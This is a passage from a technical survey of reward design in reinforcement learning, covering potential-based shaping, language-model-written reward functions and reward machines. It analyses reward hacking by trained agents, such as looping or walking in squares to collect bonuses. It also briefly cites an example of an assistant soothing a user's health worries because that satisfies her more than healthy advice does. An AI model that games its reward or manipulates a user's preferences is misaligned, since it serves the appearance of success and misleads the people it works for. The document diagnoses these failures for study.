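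The subgoals didn't work either. The check for completed subgoals looked for phrases such as "unlock the door", while the model wrote plans with steps like "Move down to reach the wall". The check never recognised a subgoal as complete, so no agent advanced to its next one. The mismatch had already appeared in a test on 20 grid tasks, where the plans covered only 55% of the subgoals that the researchers had written by hand and each plan added about five others.

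Agents with the language model succeeded in 9% of episodes, compared with 28% for agents without it. This difference is weak evidence because there were only three runs of each kind and the confidence intervals overlapped. Training also lasted only 30,000 steps, while training on this grid normally takes about 500,000.

The evidence for the method therefore consists of the proof and a numerical check on a task with only three states. Each reveals a condition that the proposition needs.

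### The leftover at the end of an episode

In the three-state task, moving forward twice takes the agent from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.90. At s₀ or s₁ the agent can instead choose "stay", which gives a reward of −0.1 and puts it back at s₀.

Hounwanou and colleagues tried four potentials. When Φ is 1 everywhere, the proof predicts that shaping should lower the return by Φ(s₀), from 0.90 to −0.10. Their table gives 0.71. The difference is the term from the far end of the telescoping sum:

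0.90 − 1 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71

They describe this term as vanishing, which it would if the task went on forever. An agent that stayed in s₂ would receive 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 on every further step, and those losses would total exactly 0.81 after discounting. Because the episode ends, the agent never incurs them.

Moving forward remains the best policy under all four potentials in the table, but not under every potential. If Φ is −3 at s₂ and 0 elsewhere, finishing has a return of 0.90 + 0.81 × (−3) = −1.53. An agent that moves back and forth between s₀ and s₁ forever loses 0.1 on every second step, for a return of −0.47. This return is higher, so the best policy under shaping is never to finish.

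The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, like the final deduction when a judge's score is redistributed. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't satisfy this condition on its own, so the programmer has to impose it. A language model that estimates progress will naturally give a finished task its highest score instead of zero.

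Setting the final potential to zero can make the reward for completing the task negative. If the potential just before the goal is 3 and success earns 1, the final step has a reward of −2. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by capping their potential at 0.9. Completing the task then always earns at least 0.1, so even an agent that has just started training gets a positive reward for it.

In long episodes, failure to set the final potential to zero can go unnoticed. With γ at 0.99, discounting the final potential of a 500-step episode back to the first step leaves only 0.7% of its size. But it counts almost fully in decisions made in the last few steps.

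### When the subgoal changes

The other condition concerns the subgoals. Hounwanou and colleagues' formula is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal on both sides. Suppose the agent arrives in s₁ and the subgoal then changes from g to g′. The step into s₁ has added γΦ(s₁, g), but the next step subtracts γΦ(s₁, g′). These are generally different numbers, so the sum no longer telescopes and keeps the term

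γ[Φ(s₁, g) − Φ(s₁, g′)]

Every later change of subgoal leaves a similar term. The proof of the proposition omits these terms because it treats the choice of subgoals as irrelevant. The counterexample below follows from Hounwanou and colleagues' formula and replanning rules, but it isn't in their paper.

We use a version of the grid in which the agent can put the key down. The score is 1 when the agent holds the key and the subgoal is "pick up the key". It is 0 in the other situations that arise in the loop, because the agent stays far from the door. We ignore discounting for now.

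| Event | Subgoal before and after | Old subgoal on both sides: Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) | New subgoal for the new state: Φ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up the key | "pick up the key" → "open the door" | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Agent puts the key down | "open the door", unchanged | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Agent waits until the planner revises the plan | "open the door" → "pick up the key" | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
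| Total for the loop | | 1 | 0 |

Every score from the planner is reasonable, since an agent without the key does need to pick it up. Yet under the published formula the agent earns 1 for each trip round the loop, much as the cyclist did. With γ at 0.99 and 20 steps per loop, endless looping is worth about 5.4. An agent that picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the goal collects less than 4 in total (1 for the task and up to 0.99 for each of three subgoals), so the best policy has changed.

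The loop can occur without the planner's timer, which violates the proposition's requirement that the next subgoal depend only on the state and the current subgoal. If the subgoal instead returns to "pick up the key" as soon as the agent no longer has it, the rule meets that requirement and the loop takes only two steps. Looping forever is then worth about 50.

The last column of the table uses the corrected formula:

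F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

Each state now has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived, so the terms cancel again. This is consistent with *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, in which Devlin and Kudenko (2012) prove that potentials can change over time without changing the best policy if F is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. One can also treat the subgoal as part of the state. Bahrpeyma classifies potentials that depend on the current step of a plan as fixed functions of a larger state, so the original theorem applies to them.

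The drawback of this correction is that completing a subgoal no longer earns anything by itself. If the agent's score has risen to 0.9 on the way to the key, switching to "open the door" resets it to 0 and cancels that gain. PRM4RL's way of counting progress solves this problem. If Φ includes the number of completed subgoals, picking up the key raises it from 0 to 1, and the agent keeps that gain while it walks to the door. If the agent puts the key down and the plan goes back a step, Φ returns to 0, so picking up and dropping the key still earns nothing overall.

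### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko's result also covers a designer who improves Φ while the agent is learning. They proved that the agent's policy can converge before the potential does, which some researchers had assumed was impossible, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never converged. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when Φ changes during learning, because the agent's initial table of values can't include later changes.

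Many learners store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which makes it easy to mix old and new potentials. Suppose the agent's old potential for s was 0.5, and an updated model now gives both s and s′ a potential of 0.9. If the program keeps 0.5 for s but uses 0.9 for s′, a step between two equally good states earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.39. Bahrpeyma notes that such a mismatch breaks the proof.

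Müller and Kudenko recompute the rewards of all stored steps each time the potential changes, so at any given moment the agent is learning from a single fixed potential and the original theorem applies. But the rewards change again at the next update, and according to Bahrpeyma, theory doesn't yet explain how a neural network can learn from a target that keeps changing.

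## Reward functions written as code

PRM4RL's progress function was a program that GPT-4o wrote once, before training. A language model can write the whole reward function the same way. The model reads the task and a list of the simulator's variables, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and writes a function that turns a state and an action into a number. The simulator runs this function after every action, so the agent can get a reward at every step without further calls to the language model.

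Writing the reward function as code removes the delay within the episode but adds one to the cycle of writing, trying and revising the reward, because testing each version requires training an agent on it. A judge's score arrives after one episode, but that training can take thousands or millions of episodes. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full training run in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

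### A good term and a bad term

Here is a short reward function for the key-and-door grid, written in Python as an illustration:

```python
def reward(step, memory):
    r = step.task_reward
    if step.has_key and not memory["key_paid"]:
        r += 0.2                     # good: at most once per episode
        memory["key_paid"] = True
    if step.moved_forward:
        r += 0.02                    # bad: on every forward step
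    return r
```

The program clears the memory at the start of each episode, so the agent can earn the key bonus only once per episode. If the agent then fails, it keeps the 0.2, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract it again. The bonus is small, though, compared with the reward for reaching the goal.

The second bonus has no limit, although it looks as sensible as the first because the agent can't reach the goal without walking. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and an agent reaches the goal in 20 actions, 14 of them forward steps. It earns 0.91 from the task, 0.2 for the key and 0.28 for walking, a total of 1.39. Another agent ignores the key and walks in a small square, three steps forward and then a turn, until time runs out. It takes 150 forward steps and earns 3.00. With γ at 0.99 the gap narrows, but walking in squares still earns more, about 1.3 compared with 1.2.

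### Templates and human comments

In 2023, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model little room for such mistakes. They wrote the reward terms themselves, and GPT-4 only chose the settings. The reward has the form

R = −[w₁n₁(r₁) + w₂n₂(r₂) + …]

Each r measures how far a quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, is from its target. The function n turns that distance into a penalty that is zero at the target, and w is the penalty's weight. To make a robot dog stand on its hind legs, GPT-4 first filled in a template that describes a pose in words. Given a second prompt, it turned the description into settings that put the torso 0.7 metres high at a pitch of 90 degrees, the front feet at 0.7 metres and the back feet on the ground.

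Without the description in words, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand to the handle. With it, the system handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated robot dog and a robot arm with a hand, compared with 50% for a system that combined ready-made skills.

Yu and colleagues gave these rewards to a planner instead of training agents on them. The planner used a physics simulation to work out good actions on the spot, so the user saw the effect of each reward immediately. One user asked for a moonwalk, watched the attempt, and explained that the robot should walk backwards while its feet swing as if it were moving forwards. Planning this way almost eliminates the delay in the design loop, but it requires a physics model that is accurate and fast enough. The preset terms also restrict what the user can ask for. Yu and colleagues note, for example, that their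 design doesn't support rewards that vary over time.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) places no restrictions on the form of the reward code that GPT-4 writes. The prompt describes the robot and the objects as Python classes and lists some useful mathematical functions. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained on the generated code did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on experts' rewards. The comparison slightly favoured the experts, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm for the experts' rewards.

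After each training run, a user can watch videos of the agent and comment in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revises the code in response. In one case, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up, and the user only noticed this after seeing the trained robot. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4's first prompt had included an expert's reward for a similar task. Without that example, the first version of the code was worse and the comments helped less.

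Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, based only on videos and learning curves. A user of such a system has to wait for a training run to finish before each comment, and can't be expected to watch hundreds of candidates.

### Searching with training runs

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person with a number. They assume that each task comes with a program that scores a finished agent, for example by its success rate or running speed. The search has four steps:

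1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code, without the original reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each function that runs, then scores the agents.
3. GPT-4 receives the best function with a summary of how training went, and writes 16 new versions.
4. The cycle runs for five rounds, and the whole search runs five times from scratch.

This adds up to 400 candidates per task. Testing that many is feasible because the simulator runs on graphics processors, which can make training up to a thousand times faster.

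The training summary addresses a credit assignment problem. The task measure scores a whole training run with a single number, which doesn't show which part of the reward function caused a poor result, just as a judge's score doesn't show which action decided an episode's outcome. Eureka therefore requires GPT-4 to write the reward as a sum of named parts, and records the value of each part throughout training. If a part's value never changes, for example, the agent isn't learning anything from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or drop it. Without these records, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

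Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% is 24 tasks and, judging by the paper's counts for the two benchmarks, includes ties. Eureka also helped train a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which no one had done before.

This success comes partly from searching more. Each expert reward was a single function, while Eureka chose from hundreds using the same measure later used to evaluate it. However, the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 functions produced better rewards than 32 functions written at once.

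*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system, is designed to make better use of past attempts. Eureka builds each round on only the best function from the previous round. RF-Agent keeps every function in a tree, where each function branches off from the one it revises. It chooses the next function to revise using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that balances high-scoring branches against rarely tried ones. The language model then revises the function in one of five ways, such as changing the weights or borrowing parts from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree.

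Gao and colleagues gave each system 80 reward functions for each of seven robot tasks. In the table, 0 is the score of agents trained directly on the task measure and 1 is the score of agents trained on an expert's reward.

| System | Average with GPT-4o-mini | Average with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 |

These averages depend heavily on a cabinet-opening task. The expert's reward barely worked there, so any improvement raises the score a lot, and RF-Agent with GPT-4o scored almost 11. Without that task, the averages from the paper's figures are about 0.8 for Eureka and 1.2 for RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini, and about 1.2 for Eureka and 1.3 for RF-Agent with GPT-4o, so the better search mainly helped the weaker model.

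RF-Agent also performed best on ten harder tasks for a pair of robot hands, where each system could try 512 reward functions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent still needs many training runs and say they want to reduce the number in future work.

### Rejecting code before training

Some bad reward functions can be caught without training an agent on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system that trains an agent on GPT-4's first reward function and records successful and failed episodes. When GPT-4 revises the function, CARD uses the new version to score these episodes. A sensible reward should rank the successes above the failures. If the new version does so at least about 80% of the time, CARD trains a new agent. Otherwise, it sends GPT-4 the error rate and an example of a wrong ranking,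 and requests another version.

CARD matched or beat expert-written reward functions on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks with only two rounds of revision. A third round clearly lowered performance on two tasks. Sun and colleagues also compared how many tokens each system exchanged with the language model and how often the generated code failed to run.

| System | Tokens per task | Code that failed to run |
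|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 2,311 | 6% |
| Text2Reward, without human comments | 1,724 | 48% |
| Eureka | 662,883 | 17% |
| CARD | 14,182 | 12% |

Xie and colleagues had reported that Text2Reward's error rate was only 10% before it used error messages to correct the code. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and partly different tasks, so these rates are probably a poor guide to how often a current model's code would fail.

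CARD's check can miss a bonus that makes it worthwhile to prolong an episode, because it compares the average reward per step while the agent maximises the total. It uses the average because successful episodes often end early, and a long failure could otherwise collect more reward. Under the illustrative function above, the successful 20-step run averages 0.07 per step and walking in squares averages 0.015, so the function would pass the check even though walking in squares earns more than twice as much in total. The check also needs at least one success for comparison, which the first agent may not provide on a hard task.

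The Gran Turismo system uses a similar filter. In each round a language model writes ten reward functions, and the system trains agents only on the five that agree best with earlier comparisons between agents. Ma and colleagues later found that the filter needed about 100 comparisons to predict success clearly better than chance. Each round of the search produced ten comparisons and the filter never had more than 30, so it probably didn't help much.

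### What goes wrong in the code

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why generated rewards fail. The experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, mainly on grid tasks. These included an 8×8 version of the key-and-door grid and KeyCorridor, where the agent has to look for the key in another room.

One method has Claude write a reward function and then debug it. An agent first trains on the function for 500 episodes, and a program checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, the program warns of reward hacking. If both the average reward and the success rate are below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses are too small. Claude receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and revises the function up to three times. A new agent then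 trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

Reward flooding, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task, was labelled the main fault in 23 of 49 revised reward functions. The bad term in the illustration comes from a real generated function, which gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, collected plenty of reward and solved the 8×8 grid only about 5% of the time.

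In another, less obvious example from the paper, Claude's first function in one run gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held the key and the door was still closed. After 25 such steps, the agent had earned as much as the one-off bonus for opening the door, and opening the door ended the per-step reward. The prompt included an instruction to give each bonus only once.

The final version left this reward out, and the new agent solved the grid 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement partly to new code that tracks how far across the grid the agent has moved. However, the printed code never adds this distance to the reward, so tracking it has no effect. The improvement more likely came from removing the flooding term, enlarging the bonus for the door, adding a penalty for getting stuck, and training for longer.

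In another 17 functions, the main fault was incorrect use of the simulator's interface. In MiniGrid, the software behind these grids, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. Claude sometimes treated these numbers as directions, so a bonus meant for walking one way could reward turning on the spot. It also used variables that didn't exist. Such mistakes don't always crash the program. The printed functions supply a default value for any missing variable, so a bonus that depends on an invented one would never be given.

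The remaining nine functions had rare or mixed faults. The table shows how often agents succeeded on the two main tasks, with nearly all figures averaged over ten runs.

| Source of the reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward, no shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude's first function | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using the results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using the results and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
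| Best of three separate functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revised using the results, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by hand | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Extra training doesn't explain the gains. Agents trained on Claude's first function for as many episodes as the full method used in total reached only 57.9% and 54.8%. But much of the benefit seems to come from the fixed list, which is the same for every task and requires no diagnosis. The warnings added another 10 and 16 points, which could be due to chance with only ten runs. So could the full method's lead over picking the best of three functions.

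Picking the best of several reward functions works because Claude's functions vary so much. In a separate test on the 8×8 grid, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five functions with five random seeds each. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. Results were less predictable on KeyCorridor, where eight of the ten runs with the full method reached about 100% success but the other two reached only 50% and 19%.

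Shaping didn't help everywhere. In FourRooms, where the agent has to find a goal in a set of connected rooms, agents without shaping had the highest success rate, 27.2%. Claude's revised functions reached 23.3%, its first functions 19.9% and the handwritten reward 17.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonuses interfered with exploration. In an easy 5×5 key-and-door grid, Claude's first functions lowered success from 99.8% to 85.3%. Success stayed below 1% on two of the hardest grids, whatever the reward.

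The warnings can also be wrong. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, earns 0.5 under the printed final function. That is at the threshold for the reward-hacking warning, although the agent is making good progress. In a small test with three runs per version, turning this warning off raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

The problem was worse for simulated running robots, whose task has no yes-or-no test of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and a high reward, so it warned of reward hacking every time, and Claude removed parts of the reward that had been working. Replacing these warnings with ones based on whether the reward was rising or falling stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement.

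### Who decides what counts as success

Eureka, RF-Agent, CARD and Wang and colleagues' fault-finding method all take the task measure as given and keep it fixed. Eureka and RF-Agent use it to score agents after training, while CARD and the fault-finding method need a success or failure label for each episode. Language to Rewards and Text2Reward can instead rely on a person who watches the behaviour and asks for changes, although the researchers evaluated both with fixed success tests.

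A preset measure of success can miss part of what people want. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic summaries with a person's comments while a simulated humanoid learned to run. They showed 20 people videos of the resulting agent and of the best agent from Eureka's ordinary search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait.

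*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which has a language model write the performance measure as well as the reward function. From a plain-language description of the robot and its goal, the model writes three programs that each rank the trained agents by a different measure of performance. LEARN-Opt then chooses the best reward function by a vote across the three rankings. It writes these programs once, after training the first batch of agents, and uses them for the rest of the search. The objective is therefore still fixed, even though no person has written it as a formula.

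Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five robot tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. LEARN-Opt's best reward functions were about as good as Eureka's or better, and much better on the cabinet task, where Eureka almost completely failed. But the average run of either system produced a worse reward function than the simulator's default on all five tasks.

LEARN-Opt therefore needs several runs, and someone has to choose among the results. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best of the ten with measures they had written themselves, such as average forward speed. A user without such a measure would need another way to choose, so the comparison doesn't fully show that LEARN-Opt can work without one.

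The Gran Turismo system started from a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. After each round of training, GPT-4.1 compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system kept the preferred agent. GPT-4.1's choices matched those of people who knew the game 74% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 79% of the time. With video alone, its agreement with them fell to 63%.

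One of the researchers then commented on the winner before the next round. The table compares the full system with two simpler versions and shows how many of ten searches produced an agent that met each standard. A valid agent stayed within limits on collisions and time spent off the track. Experts trained GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, with a carefully refined reward.

| Version | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
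|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3 |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Full system, with a language model's comments instead of a person's | 3 | 1 |

The limits came from GT Sophy's own races, so it passed by definition. A person's comments mattered more than the number of candidates in keeping agents within these limits. GPT-4.1 could tell fairly well which of two agents was better, but without these comments most of the final agents hit other cars or left the track too much.

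The comments also let the person refine the objective after seeing what it produced, which a fixed measure doesn't allow, but the opportunities to do so are rare. Ma and colleagues cut training during the search to a fifth of its full length, but each round would still take about two days. A four-round search would therefore take about eight days, even if all the agents in a round trained at the same time, and training the final agent would take another ten.

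## Goals that depend on the state or on what has already happened

When people say that a goal changes, they may mean any of four things:

- **The right behaviour depends on the current state.** A negotiator should reject a poor offer and accept a good one.
- **It depends on history.** Whether a proposal is stubborn depends on what the negotiator proposed before.
- **The user revises the goal**, for example after watching a half-trained agent.
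- **The agent's own behaviour alters what the user wants.** Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an assistant that soothes a user's worries about her health because this satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well.

One fixed objective is enough for goals that depend on the state or on history, as long as the reward can use that information.

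### Firm until the offer is good enough

Suppose Alice is bargaining over items worth 10 points to her. Her user wants her to hold firm until Bob offers at least half of those points, and then to agree quickly. On each turn she either repeats her demand or accepts Bob's latest offer. One fixed reward function is enough:

| Bob's latest offer | Alice holds firm | Alice accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 0 | −1 |
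| 5 points or more | 0 | +1 |

Alice receives a reward of −1 for accepting a poor offer and 0 for holding firm, so she holds firm. Once Bob offers 5 points, accepting gives her a reward of 1 immediately, while waiting a turn gives at most 0.9 if the discount factor γ is 0.9, so she accepts. Her behaviour changes but the reward function stays the same, and it is Markov as long as the state includes Bob's latest offer.

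A designer who thinks in terms of character traits might write this instead:

R = w₁ × firm + w₂ × agreeable

Here "firm" is 1 when Alice holds out, "agreeable" is 1 when she accepts, and the weights are constant. Bob's offer doesn't appear in the formula, so holding out for three turns and then accepting earns the same whether Bob offers 2 points or 8. A large w₂ makes Alice accept the first offer and a large w₁ makes her hold out, regardless of how good the offer is, and no pair of constant weights makes her hold out below 5 points and accept at 5 or more.

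The problem disappears if the weights can vary with the offer. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes more generally that a designer can make context-dependent weights part of the state. With a language model as judge, the user can write the condition into the prompt, but a one-word style such as "firm" omits it.

Feedback that comes only at the end of an episode makes the goal harder to learn. Suppose that in a ten-turn negotiation, Bob offers less than 5 points for seven turns and exactly 5 for the last three, and Alice holds firm until time runs out without a deal. She was right to hold firm the first seven times and wrong the last three, but a judge that reads the transcript gives a single "no", or 0. If 0 is below the average score, a policy-gradient learner makes all ten actions less likely, including the seven correct ones. Separate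 verdicts on each turn would have encouraged those seven and discouraged the other three.

This averages out over many episodes, because the same seven firm turns also occur in negotiations where Alice accepts on the eighth turn and the judge's answer is "yes".

### Why "stubborn" needs a memory

Kwon and colleagues defined a stubborn negotiator as one who keeps making the same proposal. In the shortest negotiation where this definition applies, Alice makes two proposals, each either a or b. If Bob replies the same way to either first proposal, the state at the second step contains no information about which one she made.

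A Markov reward gives r₁ for the first proposal and r₂ for the second, so the four possible negotiations have these returns:

V(aa) = r₁(a) + γr₂(a)

V(bb) = r₁(b) + γr₂(b)

V(ab) = r₁(a) + γr₂(b)

V(ba) = r₁(b) + γr₂(a)

The first two returns add up to the same four terms as the last two:

V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba)

For the reward to express stubbornness, repeating a proposal (aa or bb) must earn more than changing it (ab or ba). This is impossible, because the returns of aa and bb always add up to the same total as those of ab and ba, whatever each proposal earns at each step and whatever the discount. For example, if aa and bb each earn 1 and ab earns 0, ba has to earn 2, so the best policy is to change the proposal.

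A Markov reward can still train an agent to repeat itself. For example, a reward of 1 each time the agent proposes a makes aa the best negotiation. But the designer then has to choose the proposal in advance, and Bob may never accept it.

Adding Alice's previous proposal to the state solves the problem. The reward can then subtract 1 whenever her new proposal differs from it, so aa and bb earn 0 while ab and ba earn −γ. This works for negotiations of any length, because Alice avoids every penalty only if she never changes her proposal.

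Some styles need much more memory. A versatile negotiator never makes the same proposal twice, so the state has to include every proposal she has made. There are 24 ways to split two books, one hat and three balls, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sets of past proposals.

In *DealOrNoDeal*, Kwon and colleagues define the state as the negotiation so far, so the state already contains this history. The proof matters for reward models and judges that score one state or image at a time.

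Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that the problem is more general. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of episodes, and proved that each definition allows tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, which is close to stubbornness, an agent in a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do, and the state contains only its position. In another, the reverse of the two-step case, an agent must choose a different action in each of two states.

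Sometimes the answer depends on whether all acceptable policies must be equally good. Suppose Alice must propose a at least once in two turns. Ignoring discounting, a reward of 1 for each a gives a return of 2 for aa, 1 for ab and ba, and 0 for bb, so every acceptable negotiation has a higher return than bb, the only unacceptable one. But if the three acceptable negotiations must have equal returns, the equation above implies that bb has the same return too.

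These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment, which designers often lack. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

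### Can a reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

They start from someone's preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. Four conditions come from classical decision theory:

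1. The person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
2. The preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
4. For any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

If these hold, a utility u describes the preferences, and a reward always exists:

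reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, much as RUDDER's rewards add up to an episode's score, but they may depend on everything that has happened. A Markov reward exists only if a fifth condition also holds. Adding the same step before two possible continuations must multiply the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

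Stubbornness violates the fifth condition because the better continuation is whichever of a or b came before. Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in Abel's example with different actions in two states, and note that later work removed the violation by adding information to the state.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, keep the state fixed and emphasise how much a Markov reward then leaves out. They examine three kinds of task:

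- **Several objectives.** A single reward can rank policies correctly only if the goal is a constant weighting of the separate objectives. It can't express "make the lower of the two scores as high as possible", except in special cases.
- **Aversion to risk.** Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. With γ at 0.5 or more, no second Markov reward can turn the original return into one of the standard risk-averse utilities for every possible episode.
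- **Keeping options open.** An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". A suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but the designer would have to work out from which states a return is possible, and the resulting reward may be wrong elsewhere.

The negotiator who holds firm until Bob offers half doesn't contradict the result about weights, because her user cares whether she is firm or agreeable at each offer, not how total firmness trades off against total agreeableness.

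The two sides disagree partly about what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate accept that a Markov reward can make any single policy the best one if that policy always chooses the same action in the same state. But they argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. This seems right when language models design the rewards, since many agents in those experiments end up well short of the best policy.

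Bowling and colleagues answer the objection about risk by adding information to the state, as with stubbornness. Their answer to limits on averages is different. Suppose a user wants as many points as possible, as long as no more than 10% of negotiations end without a deal:

| Policy | Average points | Negotiations without a deal | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5% | yes |
| B | 8 | 15% | no |
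| Half A, half C | 4.5 | 2.5% | yes |
| Half B, half C | 6 | 7.5% | yes |

Policy C averages 4 points and always reaches a deal. The user prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A, which breaks the third condition. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals of this kind don't always fit their account. A user might still reasonably want such a limit. Remembering more about a single negotiation wouldn't help, because the limit applies across many negotiations.

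Other goals fail the first condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. One response is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards picks it out. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* rejects a single reward for biological goals because of the form of drives such as hunger.

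*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that rewards have historically had more to do with computational usefulness than with what they can express. A state that contains the whole history would make stubbornness and versatility expressible, but it would be less useful for computation, because an agent rarely encounters exactly the same history twice and would struggle to reuse what it had learned.

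### Reward machines

A reward machine stores only the part of the history that affects the reward. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. Here is one for the key-and-door grid, with illustrative rewards:

```
no key    -- picks up key (+0.1) -->  has key
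has key   -- drops key    (-0.1) -->  no key
has key   -- opens door   (+0.1) -->  door open
door open -- reaches goal (+1)   -->  finished
```

After each action, a separate program called the labelling function checks whether one of these events has occurred in the environment. The machine then moves to its next state and outputs the reward for that move. The agent's policy takes both the machine's state and the environment's state as input, and the reward is Markov in the two together.

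If the wall had a gap, an agent that went through it without the key would get no reward from this machine, which rewards reaching the goal only after the door is open.

Reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions. A machine for stubbornness needs a starting state and one state for each possible proposal, so the example with 24 splits needs 25 states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a classical reward machine assigns a fixed reward to each transition, so it can't represent noisy rewards. A language-model judge produces such noise when it gives different verdicts on the same behaviour.

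### Language models that write reward machines

Designing a reward machine usually takes an expert. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o design one from a description and a picture of the task. GPT-4o writes the machine, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second language model criticises the result over several rounds, though a person can do this instead. The agent receives the current instruction as an embedding, so similar instructions from different tasks give it similar inputs.

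Agents with these machines learned the key-and-door grid faster than agents given only the task's reward or that reward plus a curiosity bonus. They also solved three harder grid tasks, including KeyCorridor, on which the other methods made no progress. In a game similar to Minecraft, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. It consistently completed the sequence with the machine, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

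These comparisons don't show how much the machine's memory contributes, because hand-written bonuses for the same milestones might also have worked. A test with up to ten grid tasks at once is more informative. Agents that received the machine's rewards without its current instruction learned several tasks but struggled, and agents that received both did best. Each result comes from only three training runs.

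GPT-4o needed no human corrections for the key-and-door grid or the diamond task, but it did for several others:

| Task | Problem with GPT-4o's machine | Human correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a key to unlock a door and pick up an object | It didn't cover the agent dropping the key | Asked for a move back to the earlier stage |
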